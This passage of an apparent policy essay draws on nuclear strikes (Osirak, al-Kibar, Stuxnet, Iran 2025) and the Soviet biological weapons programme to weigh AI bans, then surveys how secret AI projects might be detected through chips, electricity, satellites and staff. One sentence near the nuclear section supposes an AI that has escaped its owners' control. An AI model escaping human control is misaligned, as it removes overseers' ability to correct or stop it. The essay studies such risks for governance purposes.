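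Saddam also brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned. According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere. The Soviet Union was already using a treaty to conceal a biological weapons programme in much the same way, and the KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their buildings and mask the heat that would reveal them.

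The strike also made the work harder, because Iraq lost its reactor and turned from plutonium to enriched uranium, a slower route. By August 1990 it had one working gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to concentrate the type a bomb needs. It planned 1,000 more, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

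### Did the strike buy decisive time?

Peter Ford, an American fighter pilot who interviewed senior Israeli policymakers, estimates in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005) that bombing Iraq's Osiraq reactor gained Israel at least five to ten years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues that this was just long enough. Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991, and inspectors dismantled its programme after that war. Jeremy Tamsett, who also defends the strike, says that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into enriching uranium, which raised engineering problems it could not solve in time.

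Reiter replies that Tamsett's estimate of the reactor's output, 25 kg of plutonium a year, is three times the Israeli estimate. He adds that the Iraqis had not finished designing a bomb by 1991, so they would probably have had no weapon even with enough plutonium. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) gives some support to Reiter's view that France would have intervened. It reports on leaked documents describing secret French plans to stop Iraq from getting the bomb.

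Much of the delay was Iraq's own fault. Braut-Hegghammer found that the secret programme made little progress until 1987, because rival agencies blamed each other and nobody dared to tell Saddam the bad news. Progress improved after Saddam's son-in-law took over and ignored a ban on seeking foreign help. Israel's attack also contributed a little to the slow start. Carpenter and Grufman, summarising Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 article, note that the attack made Iraq more secretive, which slowed the work.

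The underlying disagreement is over what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the strike there was a 40% chance he would have started a serious programme in 1981, and that it would have taken eight years to produce a bomb. Suppose also that the strike made a programme certain but stretched it to 13 years. The strike would then have cut the chance of an Iraqi bomb by 1991 from 40% to zero, but raised the chance of one by 1995 from 40% to 100%. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait meant that the programme never got that far, but Begin could not have counted on that in 1981.

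Even Ford concedes that the strike may have strengthened Iraq's desire for the bomb. He expects later strikes to gain less time than this one did, because other countries learned to harden and hide their sites.

### Counting the attacks

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear sites of states without nuclear weapons. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), he and Sarah Kreps studied 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because the bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important targets were.

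In 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which the German nuclear programme needed for its reactors. The attack set back production by a few months. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed others it didn't know about, which inspectors had to find and destroy after the war.

The finding about peacetime rests on very few of the sixteen attacks. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

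Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that successful attacks came long before the target was close to building a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. An attack on a half-built data centre would be hard to justify for the same reason.

Their earlier paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), examines when states attack nuclear programmes, using attacks that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack if they thought the rival might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive, and they were then willing to accept serious consequences to stop it. Fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not seem to hold them back. A history of violent conflict between the two countries also made an attack more likely, as did an authoritarian government in the target country. This fits Burdette and Demelash's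 view that leaders are most likely to attack a rival in AI if they think conflict with it is inevitable.

Individual decisions don't fit the statistics perfectly. Fuhrmann reports that India decided against bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation, and that the United States decided against attacking North Korea's reactors partly because it feared a war. Perhaps leaders consider attacks despite such risks, but the risks affect whether they go through with them.

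### When states held back

The American decision not to attack the Soviet Union is the closest historical parallel to the choice the first developer of a safe AI would face about other developers. From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built them, suggested in 1946 that if America were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make its own. President Truman never tried to do this. He had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also thought there was more time. When the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, it was still predicting that they would have one in about 1953. Some Americans called for strikes in the 1950s, but by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

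President Kennedy came closer to attacking China. Fuhrmann says Kennedy's government considered using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese nuclear sites, or sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. It did neither, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The table lists this and other attacks that states planned or seriously considered, and what later happened to each target's programme.

| Target | Who considered attacking | What happened later |
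|---|---|---|
| China | United States, early 1960s; Soviet Union, 1969 | Tested a bomb in 1964 and kept its arsenal |
| Israel | Egypt, 1967 | Has nuclear weapons, by almost all accounts, but has never confirmed it |
| South Africa | Soviet Union, 1970s | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Pakistan | India, 1982 to 1987 | Tested bombs in 1998 |
| North Korea | United States, 1994 | Accepted a deal that later collapsed, then tested a bomb in 2006 |

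All five countries got the bomb, and none has used it in war. Kennedy had feared that China's system of government would make it more aggressive once it had nuclear weapons, but Fuhrmann and Kreps think such worries tend to be overblown. The record is reassuring, but a single nuclear war would have changed that, and five countries over a few decades are too few to show that such a war was unlikely.

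Studying only the attacks would give a distorted picture, partly because states prefer easy targets. Iraq and Syria each had one main site when Israel struck, so these strikes make bombing look more effective than it would be against a country like Iran, which had at least six important sites by the time of Fuhrmann's survey. Attacks can also look less effective than they are, because states tend to attack the rulers who frighten them most. Such rulers might have started secret programmes anyway, so some of what looks like backlash may be determination they already had.

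We also cannot learn from the attacks alone what a leader gives up by waiting. According to HuffPost, states have usually held back because they feared an immediate conventional war more than a later nuclear one. No nuclear war has followed in the five cases above.

### Syria and Stuxnet

Israel's second peacetime strike had a better result than its first. In September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help and that was not yet running. President George W. Bush had refused to bomb it because he expected "severe blowback", but few leaders condemned the Israeli strike. Syria bulldozed what was left and did not rebuild.

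Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that a strike can end a programme if the country doesn't have the scientists to start again. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief for the journal International Security, Braut-Hegghammer similarly expects an attack to discourage a beginner, have mixed effects on a country that has made some progress, and speed up the programme of a country that can already make its own bomb material. Syria was a beginner, but it fell into civil war in 2011, so nobody can tell how long the strike alone would have held it back.

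The Stuxnet worm covertly sabotaged Iran's centrifuges by changing their speed until they broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The usual estimate is that it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Ramberg thinks cyberattacks on the centrifuges delayed Iran by only months.

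He contrasts this with the explosion in the French warehouse, which he thinks would have set Iraq back years if it had destroyed Osirak's core. The difference is how easily the victim can replace the broken part, and Iran could make its own centrifuges. But Stuxnet did not start a war, and Iran did not throw out the inspectors, so a few months' delay may have been better than a longer one from bombing.

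### A war over a programme that did not exist

The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was a preventive attack on a much larger scale. President Bush's National Security Strategy, published six months earlier, endorsed preventive force against nuclear, biological and chemical programmes. Reiter notes that several of Bush's senior officials had praised the Osirak raid. They now said Saddam was rebuilding his nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in late 2002, told the UN shortly before the invasion that they had found no sign of this. American investigators searched the country afterwards and concluded that Saddam had ended the programme in 1991.

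Western intelligence misjudged Saddam Hussein's nuclear work twice in about a dozen years. It missed a programme with thousands of staff before the 1991 Gulf War, then wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that he had restarted it. AI projects would be even harder to judge, because they need no special material like uranium that inspectors could look for.

The invasion of Iraq may have frightened other governments. Libya gave up its nuclear programme at the end of 2003, though Braut-Hegghammer says it had been failing for three decades. In 2011 Western countries bombed Libya and helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. Braut-Hegghammer thinks they would have been much more reluctant to do this if he had possessed nuclear weapons. Other rulers could conclude that giving up a programme is dangerous, so any deterrent effect of the invasion of Iraq may have been short-lived.

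### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States then sent B-2 bombers against the heavily fortified plant at Fordow. In 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, and Israel killed several scientists it associated with weapons work.

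Danny Citrinowicz, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls the strikes highly effective in *Significant achievements* (2026), and thinks they set the programme back by several years. But he also thinks Iran could enrich uranium to weapons grade within months at a small hidden plant. Both estimates can be true, because rebuilding an industry takes longer than enriching enough uranium for a bomb. Iran still has some centrifuges and people who know how to use them.

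Iran may also still have most of its enriched uranium. The IAEA's last estimate was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admitted that it did not know how much uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether Iran had stopped enriching.

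By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the strikes, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). In the latest quarter, they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. They have still not seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, but the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

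It is too early to say whether the strikes on Iran have backfired as the Osirak strike did. Nobody outside Iran knows whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb, although Citrinowicz thinks the humiliation may strengthen those who want one. Outsiders at least have more warning than they did in the 1980s, when Iraq used inspections as cover and most of the world believed its programme was dead. Because Iran has refused inspections, everyone knows there may be something to worry about.

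The strikes did not settle the dispute either. A longer war began in February 2026, and in June Iran and the United States were still exchanging attacks despite a ceasefire. Iran controlled the Strait of Hormuz, an essential route for the world's oil and gas, while the United States blockaded Iranian ports. The war may well have had causes besides the nuclear programme. But Fuhrmann had warned more than a decade earlier that Iran might respond to an attack on its nuclear sites by closing the strait, so the risk was foreseeable.

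In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage suggested, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States and partly because its sites were too scattered for bombing to achieve much. The first reason no longer held after Iran and Israel fired missiles at each other in 2024. The sites were still scattered, but Israel and the United States attacked anyway. This weakens the hope that states will leave each other's AI projects alone because strikes would not work very well.

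### Damage and knowledge

The attacks on Iraq and Iran destroyed buildings and machines, but had much less effect on what the two countries' scientists knew. Some governments have therefore attacked the scientists themselves. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* counts at least four countries that have captured, threatened, injured or killed people working on nine national nuclear programmes. Ramberg found that such killings had no material effect on Iraq's programme and apparently none on Iran's. In Iraq, expertise grew after 1981 because Saddam put thousands more people to work on the programme.

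The attackers also lost knowledge of the programmes they attacked. Before June 1981 French technicians could see what Iraq was doing at its main nuclear site, and before June 2025 inspectors could measure Iran's uranium. After the attacks, neither could. This makes a second attack harder to plan and a mistaken one more likely. It also weakens any later agreement, because inspectors would have to work out what happened in the years they missed before they could verify anything.

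### Where AI projects differ

Some differences make AI easier to stop than a nuclear programme. Very few companies make advanced chips, so a country that imports them is in Iraq's position in 1981, when France could decline to replace the reactor, though a country that makes its own chips is more like Iran with its centrifuges. A short delay may also be more useful. The leading open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a setback that would hardly matter to a ten-year nuclear programme could decide which AI project finishes first. Researchers could also use the time to make AI safer, whereas delaying a bomb helps only if the politics change.

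Other differences make an AI project harder to set back than a nuclear one. Iran's uranium is dangerous partly because it may have survived the bombing, but there is a fixed amount of it. A trained model is a file, so a single copy stored elsewhere preserves all of it. A delayed project may also need less computation when it resumes. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a project that loses two years will need only about a ninth as much. The cost of enriching uranium has not fallen nearly as fast. Data centres also earn money from ordinary customers, so their owners would want to rebuild them even if they had no interest in superintelligence.

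The targets would be more dangerous too. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies bombed them. States have considered attacking the nuclear sites of nuclear-armed countries, but the only attempt in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, both have large nuclear arsenals.

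Finally, the good results of restraint may not carry over to AI. China has not used its bombs, partly because its leaders knew that using one would bring retaliation. The same threat could restrain a government whose AI obeys it, so Kennedy's decision is a fair precedent for that danger, but a poor one for an AI that has escaped its owners' control, since threatening the owners would not stop it.

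## Did banning biological weapons drive the Soviet programme underground?

After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq carried on its nuclear work in secret. A treaty could have a similar effect, because a government that breaks a ban it has signed has to hide what it is doing. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, yet for about twenty years it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. If the ban caused this, people who want to ban advanced AI should worry. The dates suggest it mostly did not, though it gave the Soviet government a strong new reason to lie.

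### A ban without inspections

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Over the next three years, the country destroyed its stocks and turned its laboratories over to civilian work, including cancer research. Britain had already ended its programme and, in July 1969, proposed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971.

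The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's submission to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Seventy-eight countries signed the remaining text on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

The treaty forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It lets them keep germs and toxins for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a laboratory making a vaccine and one preparing a weapon could hold the same germs, and no inspector had a right to check which was which. The Soviet Union had had an offensive programme since 1928, but in June 1975 its representative told the UN disarmament conference that it had never had one, as Zilinskas (2006) recounts in *The Anti-Plague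 System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*.

### The decision to expand

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade on a history of the Soviet programme, published in 2012. Russia still keeps the military archives closed, so they relied heavily on interviews with scientists, few of whom had known what the leadership was thinking. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to start a large new programme between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971. Both dates are before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

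The old programme had been doing badly. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, and one of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, later said the military command had considered closing it. Soviet biology was also far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up, and in 1970 or early 1971 he urged the Central Committee to use the new genetics for weapons. He reportedly said that nobody there would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but several former weapons scientists said Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons themselves. He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the old programme and wanted to save it. The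 armed forces also wanted to copy any new Western technology, and they feared wars with both the United States and China.

None of these motives depended on a ban, but Soviet leaders knew one was probably coming, because they dropped their opposition to the treaty in the same year they approved the expansion. Slides from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describe the end of the American programme as a chance for the Soviet Union to gain a unilateral advantage. A hidden weapon is more valuable if the enemy has given up its own and may be neglecting its defences. The prospect of a ban could therefore have made the expansion more attractive to people who already wanted it.

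But Nixon gave up America's biological weapons more than two years before anyone signed the treaty, so the Soviet Union would have had this advantage anyway. American behaviour also probably did not matter very much. In August 1967, the Soviet leadership ordered preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme. Four years later, after the biological part of the American programme had ended, the leadership ordered a much bigger effort.

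### The civilian cover

Much of the new programme operated under Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973. It looked like a civilian drug company and did make medicines and veterinary products, but it took orders from a department of the Ministry of Defence.

*Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff. Biopreparat had just under 40 of the sites, and about 30,000 of its employees worked on weapons. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives about 70,000 staff in total and 40,000 at Biopreparat. Both draw on Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who defected in 1992. American officials thought he exaggerated how much the programme could produce, so his staff numbers may be too high as well. Even so, Zilinskas estimates that by the late 1980s the Soviet programme was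 more than ten times the size of the American programme before 1969.

Very few of these people officially knew what they were working on. Vector, Biopreparat's institute in Siberia, had 4,200 employees, and CISSM reports that only 30 were cleared to know that the work was offensive. The KGB told local people that such institutes did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of their work. Anyone who needed to know more heard that the institutes were studying defences against a biological attack. This was a good cover story because the treaty allows defensive research and such research would explain the tight security. The Ministry of Health also had a real defence programme, and most of the scientists in it knew nothing about the weapons.

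The programme's scientists could often guess what their work was for. Domaradskij said that only a child could have failed to understand. But they learned little about the treaty. *Pravda* reported that it had taken effect without printing the articles setting out what it banned, and Biopreparat's scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about it. Military scientists did know, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating. Smithson describes one scientist who vomited within minutes of learning what his research was for. He had no free press or independent parliament to turn to.

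So a secret programme can be very large without many people knowing the whole secret. This depended on a police state, though, and a company in a democracy would find it much harder to keep tens of thousands of employees quiet. (Whether an AI project could hide its computers is a separate problem.)

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) because workers had not replaced an air filter. At least 68 people died, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). About ten days after the leak, a local health official told doctors that the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

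Not everyone believed the story. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet sources, including a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims. The victims' symptoms did not fit anthrax from food. But the treaty gave the United States no right to inspect the plant. The United States could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

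Instead the Carter and Reagan administrations asked Moscow for an explanation six or seven times. Soviet diplomats answered that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente, the improvement in relations between the two countries. Soviet officials were still telling the meat story in Geneva and the United States between 1986 and 1988. By then the plant's production had moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

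The Soviet government would probably have hidden the accident even without a treaty. It already kept its military plants secret, and it sometimes refused to acknowledge natural outbreaks of disease. But the treaty gave it another reason to lie, because an honest explanation would have meant admitting that it had broken the treaty. This secrecy meant that doctors trying to save the victims received false information. A secret AI project could cause the same problem after an accident if its owners were afraid to say what had gone wrong.

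### Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He was the first senior scientist from the programme to defect, and he told British and American intelligence how it worked.

The American and British governments protested privately in May 1990. When Alibek brought the official reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him that he knew "none of what is written here is true". History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the deception. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times over the next year or so that American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev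 knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the programme that April. In September, Russia promised to let American and British experts into its military laboratories. Visits to other sites took place until 1994, but Russian negotiators demanded access to American laboratories overseas and argued about definitions until the talks collapsed in 1996. The three main military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has again denied that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

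The treaty had been in force for more than fourteen years when a defector exposed the programme, and for almost seventeen when Moscow admitted to it. Even after the admission, outsiders could not check that all of the work had stopped.

### What the ban changed

The Soviet programme had never been in the open, so it is a little misleading to say that the ban drove it underground. A secret decree created it in 1928. When Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly in 1938 that the Red Army was "fully prepared" to use germ weapons in retaliation, the civilian leadership thought he had been badly indiscreet. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, notes that American intelligence about the programme was already thin before 1972.

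The ban did mean that the Soviet programme had to be secret. Until then, international law had forbidden the use of biological weapons but not their possession, so the Soviet Union could have admitted to having them and used them to deter an attack. After the ban, it could get a military benefit from them only by surprising an enemy. Zilinskas writes that the programme was kept more secret than even nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal.

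This secrecy also shut out potential critics in Moscow. Few officers on the General Staff knew about the programme, and by 1990 only four people, including Gorbachev, were supposed to know everything about it. CISSM suggests that the programme had run out of control, with enormous factories but poor means of delivering the weapons. An open debate among Soviet generals might have exposed this waste. The ban does not fully explain the lack of scrutiny, however, because Brezhnev's Politburo also left nuclear forces, which were not banned, largely to the generals.

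Foreign governments had less reason to prepare for biological attack once their most powerful enemy had promised not to have the weapons. Zilinskas thinks all NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for one. The treaty made a dangerous situation look safer than it was, but it was not the only cause of this poor preparation, since its members could still develop vaccines and other defences.

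The end of the American programme had mixed effects on the Soviet one. Soviet scientists had learned a lot from American publications, and almost every line of research they pursued after 1972 had an earlier American counterpart. With no new American weapons research to copy, they had to do more of the work themselves. But the Soviet Union no longer had to fear retaliation with the same kind of weapon.

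### American disinformation

The United States may also have encouraged the Soviet expansion by pretending to cheat. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever" in deceiving the Soviets. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, hoping to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. They did not tell the rest of the government. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

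The false messages reached Moscow while the Soviet leadership was deciding whether to expand, so their timing fits the expansion better than the treaty's does. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Bangor Daily News reports that, at the very least, Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production because of this belief, but it quotes the book as saying only that the disinformation "may have led to" the expansion.

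Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded that the disinformation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. It does not appear in the Central Committee papers he had seen, but this is weak evidence because those papers date from 1986 onwards, long after the decision. The stronger evidence is that it is also absent from the accounts of Ovchinnikov's memorandum, and that none of the people Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard of it. Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where the supposed work was going on.

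Soviet leaders would probably have distrusted Nixon even without the false messages. Their military intelligence service often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces get money. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials suspected that the work had moved to universities and private companies, and touring an empty army building could not disprove that.

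The disinformation was therefore probably not the reason for the new programme, though it may have made the programme harder to oppose. A Soviet general who thought biological weapons were a waste of money had no good evidence that the Americans had given them up, and some of his agents were reporting the opposite. Inspections of American sites might have helped him, if the inspectors could also visit companies and universities. A government that joined an AI ban while hinting that it still had a secret project would create the same problem for anyone in a rival country who wanted to comply.

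### Did the ban leave fewer programmes?

A ban that one large country ignores could still be worthwhile if it keeps other countries from starting programmes, but the number of countries with offensive programmes seems to have risen after the treaty. A.T. Still University, an American medical university, cites official US statements that four countries had such programmes when they signed the treaty and that ten had them by 1989. These counts involve a lot of guesswork because they rest on suspicions about secret work. Lower estimates also put the peak at around 1990.

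The number of programmes might have risen further without a treaty. By the 1980s the necessary skills and equipment had spread to many more countries, most of which never used them for weapons. The treaty probably helped by making biological weapons shameful and by giving governments a reason to refuse scientists like Ovchinnikov. It also made it harder for a later American president to reverse Nixon's decision. Nobody can say how many programmes the treaty prevented, because some of these governments would never have wanted one.

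Enforcement partly explains the later decline. Carpenter and Grufman name seven countries that others still suspect of having offensive programmes: Egypt, Iran, Israel, Syria, North Korea, China and Russia. All seven were on the 1989 list, counting Russia in place of the Soviet Union. Iraq was also on it, but UN inspectors exposed its programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Smithson argues that the inspectors' success disproves the common view that biological inspections cannot work. But these inspectors had unusual powers over a defeated country, and no government would voluntarily grant such powers to a rival.

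The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system. Negotiators worked on one for years, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss some cheaters while putting American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Most other countries thought inspections could increase confidence in the treaty without catching everyone. The concern about trade secrets was reasonable, and AI companies would share it. But the Soviet case shows how dangerous a ban without inspections can be. An AI ban that relied on promises would restrain governments that keep their word or have a free press, and could leave the most dangerous project to a government that breaks its word and has no free press.

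### The chemical weapons ban

Governments tried a different approach with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Members must declare their weapons and relevant factories, which international inspectors then visit. Russia was slow to comply, and CISSM notes that it had destroyed none of its chemical weapons by April 2001. But by July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Inspectors can still miss weapons that a government doesn't declare. Syria joined in 2013, but UN-backed investigators found that it used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

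The prospect of these inspections affected the Soviet biological programme before the chemical treaty existed. By November 1986, the Politburo expected that a chemical ban would bring foreign inspectors into Soviet sites, where they might find biological weapons. It therefore began planning to destroy its biological stockpiles and the equipment for filling munitions. It had not done this in more than a decade under the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspections. The plan allowed about 18 months, but the Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat kept getting extensions, and the destruction seems to have started only in 1989.

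The Politburo planned to keep the rest of the programme. Accounts conflict over what Gorbachev approved in 1987. Zilinskas describes a secret order to scale the programme back gradually, while Smithson, relying partly on Alibek, describes a billion-dollar plan to develop new agents and build more factories. Both accounts could be true if the aim was to get rid of whatever inspectors would recognise as weapons work and keep what they might mistake for civilian work.

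MIRI's draft AI treaty is closer to the chemical ban, because it would move large groups of chips into monitored facilities. A government that wanted to cheat might give up the big data centres that inspectors could find and, as the Politburo did, continue its research in places that looked harmless.

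## Could an AI project survive in secret, and would it be more dangerous?

A Soviet weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine institute because the two needed much the same equipment. Training the most capable AI, by contrast, takes so much hardware that it is hard to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think rival governments can probably see each other's AI projects at present, because each project needs many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change.

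### What gives a project away

Few companies make or sell advanced chips, so most purchases leave records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Large data centres also use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand from 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the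 smaller ones.

Electricity records could reveal some secret AI projects. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even 16 H100s and their cooling would use as much power as about 20 American homes. They would also run day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at up to 4,000 sites. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

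This is good evidence that a government could find private groups in its own country. It is weaker evidence about a government's own secret project, because that government could withhold the electricity records. Parshall also leaves out projects that generate their own power.

Staff may be more likely than hardware to expose a secret AI project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so governments could keep track of where many of them work. He also suggests paying whistleblowers and offering their families asylum. A similar reward scheme run by the US financial regulator has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

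Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement. Three of them depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start these soon, whereas monitoring devices in or beside the chips need much more development. But nobody knows how well the human methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the secret project and how loyal they are. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that human sources will become more important as AI-generated disinformation spreads.

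### What makes a project harder to see

There are hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts, and perhaps more than a thousand, so finding one doesn't show what its owners are using it for. Developers can also divide a training run among many smaller sites, though this takes some extra computation.

The research behind better training methods is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so a secret project would eventually need a lot of hardware to find out which ones work at that scale.

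AI may soon do most of this research itself. A secret project would then have fewer human researchers who might defect or talk, which would remove one of the best clues that it exists.

A stolen model would let a project skip much of the training, which is the most visible stage. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* mentions one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, but doesn't specify whether this included a model. A thief would still need chips to run the model, and many more to improve it.

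### How large could a hidden project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent if nobody tries to hide them. They think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They suggest a rough upper limit for a secret project of about a million chips, the number that investigators might never trace. This limit is generous because it assumes that one project owns all the missing chips.

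The smuggling of American chips into China shows how much hardware can escape controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of it, but the true share could be from 10% to 80%.

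These figures show that export controls leak, but not that anyone could gather 660,000 chips in secret. Many of the known sales were small. Selling the chips is also legal inside China, so buyers there had little need to hide their purchases from their own government.

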